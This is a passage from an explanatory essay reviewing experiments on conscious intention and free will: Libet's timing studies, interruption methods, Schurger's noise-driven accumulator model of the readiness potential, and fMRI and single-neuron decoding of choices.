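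Matsuhashi and Hallett put this point 1,420 ms before the movement, far earlier than Libet's 200 ms. They explained the difference by proposing that people become aware of an intention in two stages. At a low level of preparation, Ruth can notice an intention only if a beep prompts her to look for one. At a higher level, she notices it without a prompt. On this account, the beeps pick up the first stage and the clock picks up the second, so both methods could be accurate while measuring different things.

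Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) explain in *Probing for intentions* that the early estimate rests on two assumptions. The first is that people can check instantly whether they are intending to move. If checking takes Ruth 300 ms, an intention that forms during the check will make her cancel, although she had none when she heard the beep. The estimate will then be 300 ms too early. Correcting this error would still leave the estimate at 1,120 ms, much earlier than the clock's 200 ms. The second assumption, which is harder to defend, is that stopping to check does not disturb the process that would have produced the movement. If it does, the point where beeps become scarce may not correspond to any event in an undisturbed trial.

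Gavenas and his colleagues also used interruptions to test whether the RP is connected with awareness. In 2019, Parés-Pujolràs and colleagues had found an RP-like drift before an interruption when people said they had been preparing to move, but not when they said they hadn't. This suggested that people might be able to become aware of even the early RP. But the researchers had told participants to press immediately if they were already preparing, so they could not distinguish people who had noticed their preparation from people whose movement was already under way.

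To separate these cases, Gavenas and colleagues had 24 students wait about three seconds without counting, then press a space bar whenever they liked. On about 40% of trials, a tone sounded first, and the students had to stop themselves from pressing. A second after the tone, the researchers asked them on screen whether they had been preparing to move when they heard it. The researchers treated presses within 200 ms of the tone as too late to stop, and these occurred on 24% of the interrupted trials. The students answered yes on 27%, no on 40% and "unsure" on 9%. They were more likely to say yes the later the tone came, which suggests that they were not just guessing.

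The researchers then compared the EEG just before the tone in the 20 students who had a visible RP. They found a clear RP when people had been too late to stop, but no difference between trials with yes answers and trials with no answers. The data were about 11 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. When the researchers combined the too-late presses with the yes answers as "preparing" trials, an RP-like drift appeared before the tone, much as in the 2019 study. In 2023, Parés-Pujolràs's own team ran a new experiment in which people answered with the other hand, and also found no difference in the RP.

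Gavenas and his colleagues concluded that the early readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move. Their evidence is fairly good, although the students averaged only about 20 usable yes answers each and EEG could miss a small difference.

Libet could accept that conclusion, since he thought the early RP was unconscious. The experiment is harder to reconcile with his view that the RP begins with a decision and then builds up to the movement. If it did, people who said yes would on average be further into the build-up than people who said no, so their RP would be larger. The researchers found this difference when they simulated such a process on a computer, but not in the students' EEG.

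It is unclear what the students based their answers on. One candidate is a brain rhythm of 12 to 20 cycles per second over the motor cortex, which weakens before people move. It was slightly weaker before yes answers than before no answers, a difference that was statistically significant on a standard test but inconclusive in a second analysis. The other possibility is that the answer depends on how brain activity develops in the fraction of a second *after* the tone. A simulation built on this idea could also reproduce the results. In that case, Ruth might sincerely say that she had been preparing when the tone sounded, even though her answer was based on brain activity that occurred only because she heard it.

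### Words instead of finger movements

People are rarely told to press a key at a random moment or asked whether they were preparing to move. In *Action fluency and conscious intention*, Zheng Huang, Silvia Seghezzi and Patrick Haggard used a more natural task. Fast typists had a minute to type as many words as they could from a category such as animals. A tone sometimes interrupted them between words, and they had to say whether they had been about to type the next word. If they said yes, they typed the word they had in mind.

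People were more likely to say yes the closer they were to the expected time of the next word. Huang's team estimated that they became as likely to say yes as no 1,081 ms before typing in the first experiment, with 23 people, and 1,295 ms before in the second, with 28. The uncertainty is large, and the 95% confidence interval in the first experiment ran from 395 to 1,766 ms. When the researchers corrected for likely bias in their method, both estimates rose to between 1.8 and 1.9 seconds.

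The researchers used each person's usual pace to estimate when the interrupted words would have come, and they acknowledge that they have no "ground truth" to compare the estimate with. People may also say that they are about to type "frog" as soon as they think of it, before they have started preparing their fingers. Thinking of a word and intending to move are hard to separate in this task, so the second or more before typing may include time that has no equivalent when Ruth flexes her wrist.

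In the second experiment the team also recorded EEG, and their result seems to conflict with that of Gavenas. An RP-like drift was stronger before tones to which people said yes than before tones to which they said no. But the yes tones also came closer to the expected typing, about 1,100 ms before it on average, compared with about 1,430 ms for the no tones. If the RP grows as a movement approaches, it would be larger before the yes tones even if it had nothing to do with awareness. The drift before the tones was also larger than the ordinary RP before uninterrupted words, although averaging at random points should have made it smaller. Huang's team suggest that this happened because the tones were more likely to fall in long pauses, and larger RPs tend to follow long pauses.

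The typing experiment is better evidence against the idea that people make up their intentions after acting. The typists reported what they intended to type before typing it, so they could not have inferred the intention from the action. They might still have thought of the word only when the question appeared. But even before the tone, the EEG had begun to differ between the two sides of the brain depending on which hand would type the first letter of the word they named. The effect was small, and it was not statistically significant when the researchers reanalysed 20 of the participants using a different reference for the electrodes.

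### Using one method to check another

If researchers could find a brain signal that marks the moment of awareness, they could use it to correct the reports. The paralysed man's motor cortex looked promising. On trials where his hand stayed still, its neurons began to fire more an average of 14 ms after the time he gave for his intention. Noel and colleagues treat the two as simultaneous to within about 120 ms. In 8 of the 66 neurons they examined, the amount of firing also varied from trial to trial with the time he reported, whereas chance alone would produce about three such neurons.

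However, the man misread the clock badly. On average, he placed his own hand movements 455 ms too early and the tones 512 ms too early, although he judged the interval between the two fairly well. The recordings therefore fit two possibilities. If he also placed his intentions about 455 ms too early, he really became aware of them about 440 ms after his motor cortex became active. If he timed his intentions correctly and misplaced only outside events, his awareness coincided with the motor cortex activity.

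More recordings would not remove the difficulty. Before researchers could use a brain signal in place of a report, they would have to show that it occurs just when people become aware of intending, and they would have to rely on reports to know when that is.

Scientists in other fields have sometimes managed without a standard by checking whether methods with different weaknesses give the same answer. Here the clock method and the methods that interrupt people give answers about a second apart. The two-stage theory can explain the difference by supposing that the methods measure different things, but then neither can confirm the other. The methods that interrupt people give roughly similar estimates, of between one and two seconds. But they all depend on the assumption that people can inspect their intentions without disturbing them, so they could all be wrong in the same way.

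How much these timing errors matter for Libet's result depends on their size. In his spontaneous series, the readiness potential (RP) began on average 343 ms before the reported time of intention (W), so the shifts of about 40 ms produced by tones and delayed video are too small to put W first. In the five series with a late RP, the gap was only 87 ms, and a moderate error could reverse the order. If people are aware of an intention more than a second before they move, as the interruption experiments suggest, then awareness precedes the RP even in the spontaneous series.

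Researchers can avoid some of the problem by comparing reports with each other. If Ruth always places her intentions 100 ms too late, the error cancels out when they test whether she decides earlier under one condition than another. Huang and colleagues recommend such comparisons for their own method. Libet's argument relies on comparing a report with a brain signal, so the error in Ruth's report would not cancel out.

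## What the readiness potential measures

Even if people could report the moment of an intention perfectly, Libet's argument would still need its third premise, that the start of the readiness potential (RP) is the brain's decision to move. For more than forty years after Kornhuber and Deecke discovered the RP, most researchers assumed that its slow drift reflected planning and preparation. *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012) proposes instead that most of the drift consists of random fluctuations in brain activity, which look like a purposeful build-up only because researchers line up their recordings by the time of the movement and average them.

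### A threshold and some noise

The proposal draws on research into how people judge what they see. In an accumulator model, a signal grows as evidence builds up, and the person decides once the signal crosses a threshold. A driver reading a road sign in daylight gets strong evidence, so the signal climbs quickly. In fog the evidence is weak, and random brain activity has more influence on when the signal reaches the threshold.

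When Ruth flexes her wrist for Libet, she has no evidence at all about when to do it, because no moment is better than any other. Schurger and colleagues suggested that her brain uses the same mechanism anyway. Agreeing to flex at some point brings her motor system close to the threshold, and sooner or later a random fluctuation takes it across. They described this with one equation:

dx = (I − kx)dt + cξ√dt

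- x is the level of activity, in arbitrary units, and dx is how much it changes during a short time dt. The researchers used steps of one millisecond.
- I is a steady upward push, which they call urgency. It represents the mild pressure on Ruth to get on with it, since she knows that the experimenters want a movement on every trial.
- k is the leak. Activity drains away at a rate of k times x, so the higher it is, the faster it falls.
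- ξ is a random number, drawn afresh at each step from a bell curve centred on zero, and c sets the size of these random changes. They partly cancel out over time, so their total grows only with the square root of the time, which is why the equation has √dt in it.

Ruth moves when x first reaches the threshold. The values that best matched real volunteers' behaviour were 0.11 for I, 0.5 for k and 0.298 for the threshold, with c fixed at 0.1.

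Without the noise, the activity would rise until the push and the leak balanced. They balance when I equals kx, so the activity would level off at I/k, or 0.11/0.5 = 0.22. Starting from zero, it would cover 63% of the distance in two seconds and 86% in four. It would then stay just below 0.22, and Ruth would never flex.

The noise keeps pushing it away from that level. *Nonstationary Stochastic Dynamics Underlie Spontaneous Transitions between Active and Inactive Behavioral States* identifies the equation as the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which is standard in physics. The process behaves like a ball randomly jolted around in a bowl. Its standard deviation, the typical distance from the resting level, is c/√(2k), which here is 0.1/√1 = 0.1.

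The threshold is 0.298 − 0.22 = 0.078 above the resting level, or about 0.8 standard deviations. If crossing the threshold didn't trigger a movement, the activity would be above it roughly a fifth of the time. A crossing is therefore likely fairly soon, but its exact moment depends on the noise. If the threshold were twice as high, it would be almost four standard deviations above the resting level, and Ruth might not move for hours.

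### Why the average ramps up

The equation includes no plan to move that starts a second in advance, but a ramp can still appear. Suppose Ruth tosses a fair coin repeatedly and leaves for her run as soon as heads are three ahead of tails. Someone who studies only the tosses just before she leaves will find that the last two are always heads, although the coin is fair. Heads are three ahead when she goes, so they were two ahead one toss earlier. Two tosses earlier they must have been one ahead, because if they had been three ahead she would already have gone. The second-last toss still isn't a decision to run, because two heads in a row also come up when heads are far behind, and then Ruth stays where she is.

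The model works in much the same way. On each simulated trial, the activity fluctuates until it happens to reach 0.298, and the researchers line up the trials on that moment, so every trial has the same value there. Activity can't change much in a few milliseconds, so it must also have been high just before. Further back, the trials have less in common. On one the activity was climbing steadily, on another it had dipped and recovered, and the average is closer to the ordinary level. Because the RP is a negative voltage, the researchers turn the average upside down. The result is a smooth drift that gets steeper towards the movement.

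A simplified calculation gives the shape of the rise. Averaged over every moment when the activity is at the threshold of 0.298, including returns to it, the activity s seconds earlier was 0.22 + 0.078e^(−0.5s). That is 0.267 one second earlier, 0.249 two seconds earlier and 0.237 three seconds earlier. If the activity carried on undisturbed, its average after those moments would fall along the same curve, so the rise is not evidence of a plan to reach the threshold. Schurger and colleagues used only the first crossing on each trial, which makes the curve steeper near the end.

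A curve like this has no starting point. Traced back in time, it gets closer and closer to the ordinary level without reaching it, so the "start" depends on how small a difference the researcher counts. This may be partly why the gap in Libet's five late series depended so heavily on how his team measured the start. *What Is the Readiness Potential?* (Schurger, Hu and colleagues, 2021) argues that if the start of the RP is not an event on any single trial, it makes no sense to ask whether it came before the conscious intention. The paper acknowledges, though, that some published RPs look more like straight ramps, which would have a definite start, and that the reason for the difference is unclear.

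Libet's data cannot rule this explanation out because his computer kept no record of drifts that faded without a movement. Travers and colleagues searched continuous recordings, which would also capture any drifts that faded, but the RP on a single trial is about ten times weaker than the rest of the EEG. Schurger, Hu and colleagues therefore expect any such search to turn up chance resemblances unrelated to the weak fluctuations in the model. They think settling the question will probably require electrodes inside the brain.

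### Interrupting people with a click

To test the model, Schurger's team had 16 people do a version of Libet's task, pressing a button with their thumb instead of flexing a wrist. Participants typically waited between 5 and 20 seconds before pressing. The researchers chose the threshold, leak and urgency to match these waiting times, without using the EEG. They then checked whether the same values would also reproduce the shape of the recorded RP. The simulated curve accounted for 96% of the variation in the average RP from three seconds to 150 ms before the press. The researchers left out the last 150 ms, which they attributed to carrying out the movement once the activity had crossed the threshold.

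That is a fairly demanding test, because values near the chosen ones fitted the RP less well. But a planning process could also produce a smooth rise, so the fit shows only that noise can produce the RP. The team therefore looked for a prediction that would not follow from planning.

If activity is always fluctuating, it will sometimes be close to the threshold when the person isn't about to move. Suppose Ruth has to press the button as soon as she hears a click. If her activity is at 0.28 when the click comes, it is only 0.018 below the threshold, and she should respond faster than if it were at 0.15, which is about eight times as far below. So the fastest responses should follow an RP-like drift that begins well before the click. The planning view gives no reason to expect this, since nobody can prepare for a click that comes without warning.

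After 50 trials of the ordinary task, the participants did another 150 in which a click could come at a random moment, and they had to press as fast as possible if they heard it. For the 13 people with usable recordings, the researchers compared each person's fastest third of responses with the slowest third. In the half-second before the click, the voltage was more negative on the fast trials than on the slow ones, at the same electrodes that had picked up the readiness potential.

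A click sometimes coincided with a movement already on its way, which could look like a fast response. The researchers had asked people to say "coincidence" when this happened, and excluded those trials, about 4% of the total. The fast responses also came no later in the trial, on average, than the slow ones, which suggests they weren't caused by people becoming readier to press as each trial went on.

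A defender of Libet could suggest that unconscious preparation begins several times in each trial and usually leads to no movement. Schurger's team replied that this is practically their own view, with "preparation" in place of "fluctuations". They added that on Libet's account people would have had to cancel these movements consciously, but nobody reported doing so repeatedly.

Attention is harder to rule out as an explanation. The middle third of responses looked much like the fastest third, so the difference came mainly from the slowest third. People may have been slow when their minds had wandered, and EEG also shows a slow negative drift when people are waiting attentively for a signal. If so, the drift before the click could reflect attention rather than closeness to a threshold. The researchers concluded only that the RP could reflect spontaneous activity, and said their study did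 not prove that it does.

### When people decide not to move

Another way to avoid the selection problem is to record what happens when people decide against moving. Judy Trevena and Jeff Miller did this in *Brain preparation before a voluntary action* (2010), using a tone that came at an unpredictable time. In some series, participants always tapped a key when they heard the tone. In others, they waited for the tone and then decided whether to tap or keep still. The EEG before a decision to move was no stronger than the EEG before a decision not to move. Trevena and Miller concluded that the signs Libet had relied on are not specific to preparing a movement, and so do not show that movements begin unconsciously.

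Trevena and Miller's result would be a problem for Libet if they had recorded the same signal as he did, but Gomes (2010) argues in *Preparing to move and deciding not to move* that they hadn't. Their signal barely reached 2 millionths of a volt, whereas Libet's RPs could easily reach 10. It also rose slowly in a straight line, starting more than two and a half seconds before the tone, without the distinct upturn of Libet's curves. Gomes identifies it as a contingent negative variation, the drift that appears when one signal warns people that another is coming. The clock's appearance on the screen would be the warning and the tone the second signal. Trevena and Miller had themselves suggested that people might be anticipating the tone.

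Gomes also points out that Libet's volunteers chose when to act, while Trevena and Miller's chose only whether to act, at a moment the experimenter had set. Trevena and Miller also told people to tap on about half the trials, which is hard to do without some planning from one trial to the next. These are strong objections. The experiment shows that a slow negative drift can come before a decision without favouring movement, but it leaves open whether Libet's larger drift has the same origin.

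*The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, by Jeay-Bizot and colleagues, reports a more recent experiment that kept the free choice of timing. Fifteen people viewed a series of landscape photographs. On some trials they pressed a key whenever they wanted to bring up the next photograph, and on the others it changed by itself after a similar wait. The researchers trained a computer program to tell the two kinds of trial apart from the brain recordings. It did so very well from about 100 ms before the press, but not reliably before that, even though the average recording showed a build-up starting much earlier. They interpret this to mean that the brain commits to moving only at the last moment.

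The paper's reviewers at the journal eLife were only partly convinced. One noted that failing to find an early difference in 15 people doesn't show that there is none, and that the program seemed to do slightly better than chance at earlier times. The program also used half a second of recording for each judgement, so its success at 100 ms may have drawn on activity from as early as 600 ms before the press. The same reviewer's more basic objection was that even a clear early difference would not refute the accumulator model, which also has activity rising before the threshold. To tell the two views apart, researchers need to know whether the person could still have decided either way once the early activity had begun.

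### Noise, planning and expectation

Other findings fit the model without establishing it. In crayfish, neural activity builds up for one to two seconds before they spontaneously begin to walk. Schurger's team suggest that humans and crayfish share this build-up because nervous systems in general have slow random fluctuations, although in crayfish it could also reflect preparation to walk. In rats, a leaky accumulator accounts for the rising activity in a motor area before they give up waiting for a large reward and take a small one. Later work described in the 2021 review traced the random part of the timing to that area and steadier influences to a region further forward in the brain.

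Noise could also produce an RP in more than one way. Some neuroscientists propose that the voltage over the motor areas is always drifting slowly, and that people are more likely to move during a negative phase. Averaging the voltage before movements would then pick out these phases and produce an RP without an accumulator. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, revised his own model, which had treated noise as a series of independent jolts. In the brain, the slow components of noise are stronger than the fast ones, so a high value tends to stay high for a while. With such noise, even the input to the accumulator can show a ramp on average.

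The equation treats the activity of a whole brain region as a single number, so it does not explain how neurons would produce the fluctuations. In 2024 Gavenas and colleagues, including Schurger, simulated spontaneous activity in simple networks of neurons to address this. Technology Networks' *How the Brain Initiates Spontaneous Actions* reports that the simulations show how spontaneous action can arise without input from the environment, and that they bear on where the slow ramp comes from. *Spontaneous emergence of slow ramping prior to decision states* (Griffin, Schurger and Garagnani, 2025) reports a similar ramp in a simulation built to resemble the frontal and temporal areas of the human brain. Both results make the explanation more biologically plausible, but a simulation cannot show that people's brains do the same thing. Breathing had seemed to influence the RP, but *No evidence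 for modulation of the readiness potential by respiratory phase* (Jeay-Bizot, Chishti and colleagues, 2026) reports no such effect when people breathed naturally.

Some of the evidence for planning comes from how much the EEG varies between trials. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues, 2018), people waited for a target to appear on a screen. In one condition they could skip the wait whenever they chose, and in the other they skipped when instructed. The recordings became more alike from trial to trial before both kinds of skip, but more so when people chose the moment themselves. This suggests that a consistent process leads up to a self-chosen action.

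An accumulator model could reproduce the result if the researchers assumed that the noise shrinks before people act. Schurger, Hu and colleagues treat this as a modest addition to the model, and argue that a change before an event need not be intentional preparation for it. That is true, but the addition weakens the model's appeal, which was that it needed no special process leading up to the movement. A systematic fall in noise looks like such a process.

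The RP also depends on what people expect their action to do. *The Readiness Potential Reflects the Reliability of Action Consequence* (Wen, Minohara and colleagues, 2018) found that the RP differed between presses that always produced a beep and presses whose outcome varied. *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome* (Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with 36 people who pressed a button at their own pace, in a design that varied how well they could predict what would follow. If the RP were only fluctuations unrelated to the action, it would not vary with the action's consequences. But expecting a beep isn't deciding to press, so these studies don't support Libet's premise either. The 2021 review also cites decision tasks in which people showed an RP without moving.

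The most direct challenge comes from *A brain-wide, trial- and time-dependent deterministic drive for self-initiated action decisions*, which reports recordings from single neurons in eight brain areas while mice chose when to act. The activity predicted when the mice would act, up to several seconds ahead. It behaved like a steady push that accelerated as the action approached, and its starting level and speed varied from trial to trial. Noise affected the timing, but the push was enough to trigger the action even without noise. In the equation, the term *I* would be large enough to carry the activity over the threshold, and would vary between trials.

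An earlier paper, *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice*, also reported predictions several seconds ahead. But it compared activity before actions with activity at random moments in the same trials, all of which ended in an action, so it has the same selection problem.

In the newer study, "deterministic" means that something other than noise accounts for most of the timing, not that determinism is true. It is also unclear whether people flexing a finger on request resemble mice choosing when to act. Current evidence does not support the view that the RP is purely random, and it supports even less the view that a decision occurs at the RP's start. The RP probably combines slow fluctuations, expectation and some preparation, in proportions that change with the task.

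### What the model would mean for free will

If the model is right, premise 3 is false and Libet's argument does not establish step 4. The brain's decision to move now would be the crossing of the threshold, which Schurger's team place about 150 ms before the button press. They compare the crossing to tipping the first domino in a row, because the movement could still be stopped afterwards. In their experiment the average W time was 152 ms before the press, so they infer that people are fairly accurate about when they decide.

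The two times agree to within 2 ms, but this may be luck, because both are uncertain. The 150 ms figure is when the EEG began to differ sharply between the two sides of the head, which the researchers took as a sign of the crossing. W time can shift by tens of milliseconds with the experimenter's wording or a late beep. Nothing in the model implies that people should notice the early RP, which fits Gavenas and colleagues' finding that the early RP was no larger when people said they had been preparing to move.

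Even a perfect match in timing would not show whether the conscious intention helped to cause the movement. The crossing might cause the awareness and the movement separately, just as a lift's arrival rings a bell and opens the doors. But an intention that did help to cause the movement could have the same timing. Jeay-Bizot (2026) concludes in *From intention to action* that neuroscientists have not yet shown that decisions appear in brain data before people are aware of them. That removes one argument against conscious initiation but is not evidence for it.

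Perhaps Ruth's consciousness acts earlier, by setting the threshold or the push towards it. Cheron and Cebolla describe the whole build-up as consciously guided, because the volunteers had already decided to make the movement. Agreeing to flex plausibly made a difference, since the volunteers probably would not have flexed their wrists otherwise. But the equation contains no term for awareness, and Schurger's team estimated the threshold and the push from waiting times alone. If they had told people to hurry, the push would presumably have increased. That would show that instructions people understood had changed the build-up, but a further experiment would be needed to show that the change depended on being *conscious* of the instructions.

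### Whether noise is any better than an unconscious decision

A sceptic can reply that Ruth has gained nothing. Either an unconscious decision moved her wrist or a random fluctuation did, and she controlled neither.

The sceptic may well be right about the exact moment of the movement. If acting freely required conscious control over whether the participant's wrist moved now or half a second later, noise would rule it out as surely as an unconscious decision would. But the two explanations differ over what was already settled when she became aware of wanting to move. On the sceptic's reading of Libet, her brain had already made the decision without her, and her awareness came too late to affect it. If the early drift is a fluctuation, nothing had yet committed her to moving, and the fluctuation could have faded as others had earlier in the trial.

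The noise also determined only the timing of a movement that Ruth had already agreed to make. People often leave choices to chance deliberately. Two friends might toss a coin to choose between equally good restaurants, and nobody thinks the coin has taken away their freedom to eat out. Schurger, Hu and colleagues expect many compatibilists to accept this, as long as reasons determine the choice when there are any. Some of the alternatives they describe would give Ruth a larger role in the timing too. For example, she might silently rehearse the movement every so often and flex when a rehearsal happened to coincide with a favourable fluctuation.

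The equation shows how a reason could trigger a movement without help from noise. With a leak of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.298, any push above 0.149 is enough to carry the activity across the threshold. If Ruth has an excellent reason to move her hand, such as a hot pan, the push might rise from 0.11 to 1. The activity would then head for a resting level of 2 and cross the threshold after about a third of a second. Noise would typically shift that moment by less than a tenth of a second. One mechanism could therefore produce both random and reasoned actions, but whether it does is an empirical question. In *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026) looked for such accumulation in both free and forced choices.

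The sceptic has a stronger reply, which is that the accumulator might itself be unconscious. An unconscious process would then still make the decision, only later than Libet thought. The model is compatible with this, but the sceptic would need new evidence that consciousness plays no part, because the half-second head start no longer proves it.

The model doesn't establish whether the noise is the indeterminism libertarians might hope for, because "random" in the equation means only that the fluctuations follow a certain statistical pattern. Schurger's team simulated them on an ordinary computer, which generates its random numbers deterministically, and the ramp still appeared. Even if the fluctuations in Ruth's brain were undetermined, a libertarian would have to explain how she controlled them. Some libertarians hold that the agent herself must cause a free action, without anything else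 causing her to do so. They would have to show that the jolt that moved Ruth's wrist was something she did.

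## Predicting a choice and stopping it in time

Libet gave his volunteers only one movement to make, so the readiness potential (RP) could at most reveal that Ruth was about to flex her wrist, not which of several options she would choose. In neuroprediction experiments, researchers record brain activity while a person chooses between two options, then check whether activity before the time she says she decided differed according to which option she chose. If a recording could show, while Ruth still thought the choice was open, that she was going to pick the run, it would threaten conscious control more than the RP does, since the RP is a slow drift whose meaning is disputed.

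### Left or right, add or subtract

*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon et al., 2008) describes the best-known attempt, which used functional MRI. Ruth would lie in the scanner and watch a stream of letters that changed every half-second. Whenever she felt the urge, she would press a button with her left or right index finger. She would then be shown the last three letters and a # sign, and pick the letter that had been on the screen when she decided, or the # if she had decided before those three appeared.

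The letters time decisions less precisely than Libet's clock, but an error of a few hundred milliseconds matters little if the brain activity comes several seconds earlier. People waited 21.6 seconds on average before pressing, and they reported making 88.6% of their decisions in the last second before the press.

The researchers found two regions where the pattern of activity differed before left and right presses. One was the frontopolar cortex, just behind the forehead. The other was towards the back of the brain, on the inner surface where the two halves face each other, and included the precuneus and part of the posterior cingulate cortex. The difference appeared in the scans seven seconds before the reported decision. Since blood flow lags behind the firing of neurons, the neural activity could have occurred up to ten seconds before the decision. Predictions based on these patterns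 were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Other regions, in and near the supplementary motor area, held information about *when* people would press a button, starting about five seconds beforehand, but little about which one they would press.

Critics objected that pressing a button is too simple a movement to represent human decisions. Soon and his colleagues replied with another experiment in 2013, which Soon (2017) includes with the 2008 study in his dissertation, *The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions*. People decided whether to add or subtract the next two numbers on the screen. Four possible answers then appeared in random positions, so nobody could prepare a finger movement while deciding. In the 17 people whose data the researchers analysed, activity in the same two areas predicted the choice four seconds ahead, or about seven allowing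 for the lag in blood flow. Accuracy was 59.5% near the front of the brain and 59.0% near the back.

### Training a decoder

A decoder is a computer program that learns to tell two kinds of brain pattern apart. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks, which were 3 mm across in the 2008 study, and measures the signal in each. If the program had only two blocks to work with, A and B, it could plot each pattern as a point on a graph, with A's signal on one axis and B's on the other. If the signal in A tended to be slightly stronger before left presses and the signal in B before right presses, the two kinds of point would form overlapping clouds. The program would draw the line that best separated them and label each new pattern by the side it fell on.

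Soon and his colleagues did the same with small spheres of about 125 blocks, so that each pattern was a point in a space of about 125 dimensions. Each person completed ten five-minute runs. The researchers trained the program on nine runs and then used it to label the patterns in the tenth. They repeated this until every run had served once as the test, so the program was never tested on patterns it had been trained on. They then moved the sphere and repeated the procedure until they had covered the scanned part of the brain at each point in time.

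For each run, the researchers estimated one typical pattern for all the left presses and another for all the right presses, and the program labelled these patterns rather than individual presses. The timings suggest about eleven presses per run, so each pattern summarised five or six. Averaging reduces noise, so accuracy for a single press would probably have been below 60%. The researchers also lined up the recordings by the moment of the decision, which they knew only afterwards, so nobody at the scanner could have predicted Ruth's choice seven seconds before she pressed.

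For any one sphere and moment, each person provides twenty tests, two patterns from each of ten runs. An accuracy of 60% means twelve correct out of twenty, and random guessing would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. The result is therefore convincing only as an average over all 12 people in the analysis. The accuracies in the 2013 experiment also come from the best-performing spot in each region. Chance usually inflates the best result from a search of many places, so the true accuracy is probably somewhat lower.

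### How much a prediction tells you

Percentages make weak predictions look better than they are, because guessing already gets half the answers right. A fairer measure is information, which is counted in bits. One bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. For two equally likely options, a decoder that is right with probability *p*, whichever option it names, provides this many bits:

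1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is zero at 50% accuracy, about 0.03 at 60%, about 0.28 at 80%, and one at 100%. At 60%, the decoder therefore provides only about 3% of the information an observer would need to be certain which button Ruth will press. A prediction of "left" still leaves odds of 60 to 40, which is nearly as uncertain as before.

### Predicting without a scanner

Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?*, predicted presses about as well without recording any brain activity. They had 20 students in Glasgow make 32 choices each in the left-or-right task, and trained the same kind of program to predict each press from the previous one. Soon's team had scanned only people who pressed the two buttons about equally often in a trial session. For the 12 students who met a similar standard, the program was right 61.6%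 of the time.

The program succeeded because people are bad at behaving randomly. One student pressed left 14 times and right 18 times, a nearly even split, but switched hands on 25 of 31 possible occasions. The program predicted that student's presses with 82% accuracy. Across 19 of the 20 students, however, accuracy was only 55.4%, not significantly better than chance. The other student had pressed left 31 times out of 32, leaving too few right presses to train on. In a second experiment, where people chose between adding and subtracting, the previous choice predicted the next with 64.1% accuracy.

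Lages and Jaworska suggested that the scanner might have picked up traces of the previous press, or of an intention to repeat it or switch. They did not think their results were enough to dismiss the brain findings, and Soon has a good reply to the first suggestion. In his experiments, the previous choice predicted the next about 62% to 64% of the time. At 63%, a decoder that was really reading the previous choice would have had to read it correctly about 88% of the time to predict the next one correctly 60% of the time. Even in the motor cortex just after a press, where the signal was strongest, decoding accuracy stayed below 80%.

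This argument doesn't rule out a smaller effect, since reading the previous choice with 75% accuracy would still predict the next one with 56% or 57% accuracy. But Soon's team also tested the suggestion directly. They trained decoders to find the previous choice in the regions that had predicted the next one, and the decoders did no better than chance.

The evidence therefore favours a real but weak signal about the coming choice, but that signal need not be an unconscious decision. After pressing left, Ruth might begin to lean towards the right, and her brain activity would then predict her next press by reflecting that leaning. Soon accepts that earlier choices influence later ones.

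She might even have been aware of leaning. Lages and Jaworska point out that people could have had a changing intention to press one button or the other, and reported a decision only when they acted on it. Soon's team had asked people to relax and not to plan. The team also invited eight of them back and let them name any letter from the previous ten seconds, and they still placed their decisions about a second before the press. That is evidence against an earlier conscious *decision*, but nobody asked them about passing thoughts such as "maybe right this time". In a further experiment, seven people chose a hand when cued, and the frontopolar cortex carried information about the choice as they consciously made it, so activity there does not show that a process is unconscious.

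### Recording from single neurons

Electrodes inside the brain have allowed more accurate predictions. Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, studied 12 people who had electrodes implanted because of severe epilepsy. The patients watched a Libet clock, pressed a key with the right index finger whenever they felt the urge, and reported when the urge had come. Their average W time was 193 ms before the press, close to Libet's figure.

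The paper reports 1,019 neurons, but only 323 were clearly separate cells. The rest were signals from small groups of neurons that the researchers could not tell apart. Of the 760 units on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, 128 changed their firing rate in the last 400 ms before W, compared with a baseline period between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before W. One unit's rate rose from about 4 to 12 spikes per second, beginning about 700 ms before W. Others slowed, and a few almost stopped firing.

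The researchers then trained a decoder on 256 units from the supplementary motor area and the neighbouring presupplementary motor area. It was right more than 80% of the time half a second before W, though the paper's summary gives that accuracy for 700 ms before W. With 512 units from across the frontal regions, accuracy half a second before W reached nearly 90%.

These figures measure how well the decoder distinguished activity shortly before W from activity in the baseline period. There was only one key and one finger, so there was no choice between actions for the decoder to predict. Its 0.28 bits of information were about whether a decision was near.

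The 256 units also came from several patients. The researchers combined recordings made at different times, as if all the neurons had been in one brain, and assumed that units on different electrodes varied independently. In one session where they recorded 37 units at once, the accuracy half a second before W was 73%. They also estimated when W would occur by applying a decoder to successive moments. The estimates from 512 combined units were on average 152 ms too early, with a typical spread of 370 ms.

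Three other patients did choose between their left and right hands. Fried and colleagues report that neuronal activity predicted the choice well above chance, but the analysis included only 83 units.

The results show that the activity before W occurs in individual neurons and is not just a product of averaging scalp recordings. They are weaker evidence that the decision had already been made, because every trial analyzed ended in a key press, the same selection problem as in Libet's averages. Fried's team suggest that the feeling of will arises when the combined firing crosses a threshold. If so, the firing half a second earlier could be approaching the threshold without being certain to reach it.

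### Later attempts

Better equipment has not obviously improved the long-range predictions. Bode, He and colleagues (2011) repeated the left-or-right experiment in a more powerful scanner that recorded finer detail (*Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*). Their predictions were 57% accurate, according to Lages and Jaworska. The review *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* gives an accuracy range of 55% to 60% for such studies.

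Jeay Bizot (2023) reports a less favourable result in a conference abstract. Some participants waited until the last possible moment to decide what to do. Their brain activity began to change a second or more before they pressed a button, but a decoder could not predict which option they would choose until just before the movement. This suggests that the early activity was general preparation, although scalp recordings could miss patterns that a scanner detects.

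### Libet's veto

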